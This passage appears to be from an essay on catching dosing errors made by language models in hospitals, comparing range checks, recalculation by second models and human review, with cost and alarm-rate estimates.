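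A more accurate model can make patients safer even if reviewers check its doses less carefully. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that gets one dose in 100 wrong with one that gets one in 700 wrong, and its reviewers grow complacent and catch a third of errors instead of two thirds. In 10,000 doses, the old model makes 100 errors, and about 33 get past the reviewers. The new one makes about 14, and about 10 get past. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, the new model would be safer, provided its errors were no more harmful. But the hospital would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch two thirds of errors.

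A hospital could measure this with software that counts how often a pharmacist opens the child's weight or the dosing rule before approving a dose. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures a language model's checking in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviews drafts that may contain one wrong figure from a company's accounts, while the experimenters set how often drafts are wrong and count how many lines of the accounts the model looks up. The study of the prevalence effect also tests a possible remedy in a field experiment, raising the share of rare cases among the practice items that reviewers get feedback on while leaving the mix of real cases unchanged.

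### Interrupting a person last

This suggests asking people to check as few numbers as possible, most of them worth checking. Software can first block values that no child could need, such as 80 mg of epinephrine for the 8 kg baby. It can then check doubtful values with a second calculation and alert a person only if the doubt remains.

Blocking a model's number causes less delay than blocking a doctor's order. The hard stop on warfarin delayed treatment because a person had to find a way around it, but software can reject the model's number and request another within seconds. If the second number is also impossible, the software can withhold the result and call a pharmacist.

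The table compares ways of arranging the later steps for 10,000 numbers, 100 of them wrong. The range check performs as it did in Nusrat's test. Each calculation by another model catches 97% of errors and differs from 2% of correct numbers, rates typical of the strongest checkers. Its mistakes are independent of those of the other checks.

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Errors missed |
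|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check only | 37 | 495 | 7% | 63 |
| Range check, then recalculate what it flags | 36 | 10 | 78% | 64 |
| Recalculate every number | 97 | 198 | 33% | 3 |
| Recalculate every number, then recalculate disputed ones | 94 | 4 | 96% | 6 |

Recalculating only the unusual values makes the alarms much more believable, but it misses the 63 errors that looked normal. At half a US cent each, recalculating all 10,000 numbers would cost about $50, so there is little reason to recalculate only the unusual ones.

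The figures in the last row are too good to expect in practice, because an ambiguous question that misleads one model may also mislead the next. In the radiology study by Kim and colleagues, the separate re-check cut false alarms only by about half, from 151 to 74. Re-checking should work better for doses, because a calculation has a more definite answer than most questions about a report's wording. A narrower task gives some support for this. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial program that searched for reports confusing left and right. Only 36% of its alarms on 898 reports were correct, while a generative model assessed the reports with 97.4% accuracy.

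The extra steps save money mainly by saving people's time. Kim and colleagues value a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each flagged report takes a minute to review, reviewing the 191 flagged by the simplest version would cost about $905, and reviewing the 88 flagged by the three-pass version would cost about $417. Running the models cost less than $10 in both cases.

Researchers and hospitals have tried parts of this arrangement separately. Zhao and colleagues tested software that rejects invalid values, Kim and colleagues tested the re-check on stored reports, and some hospitals already have pharmacists screen alerts before a doctor sees them. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on doses from a language model, with staff at work and errors as rare as they normally are.

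Such a test should also compare ways of wording the final alarm. A nurse can act quickly on an alarm that includes a corrected dose, but will then expect that answer, as in a primed double check. An alarm that shows only the child's weight, the rule and the strength of the solution would take longer to resolve, because the nurse would have to work out the dose again. But it might more often keep someone from replacing a correct dose with a wrong one.
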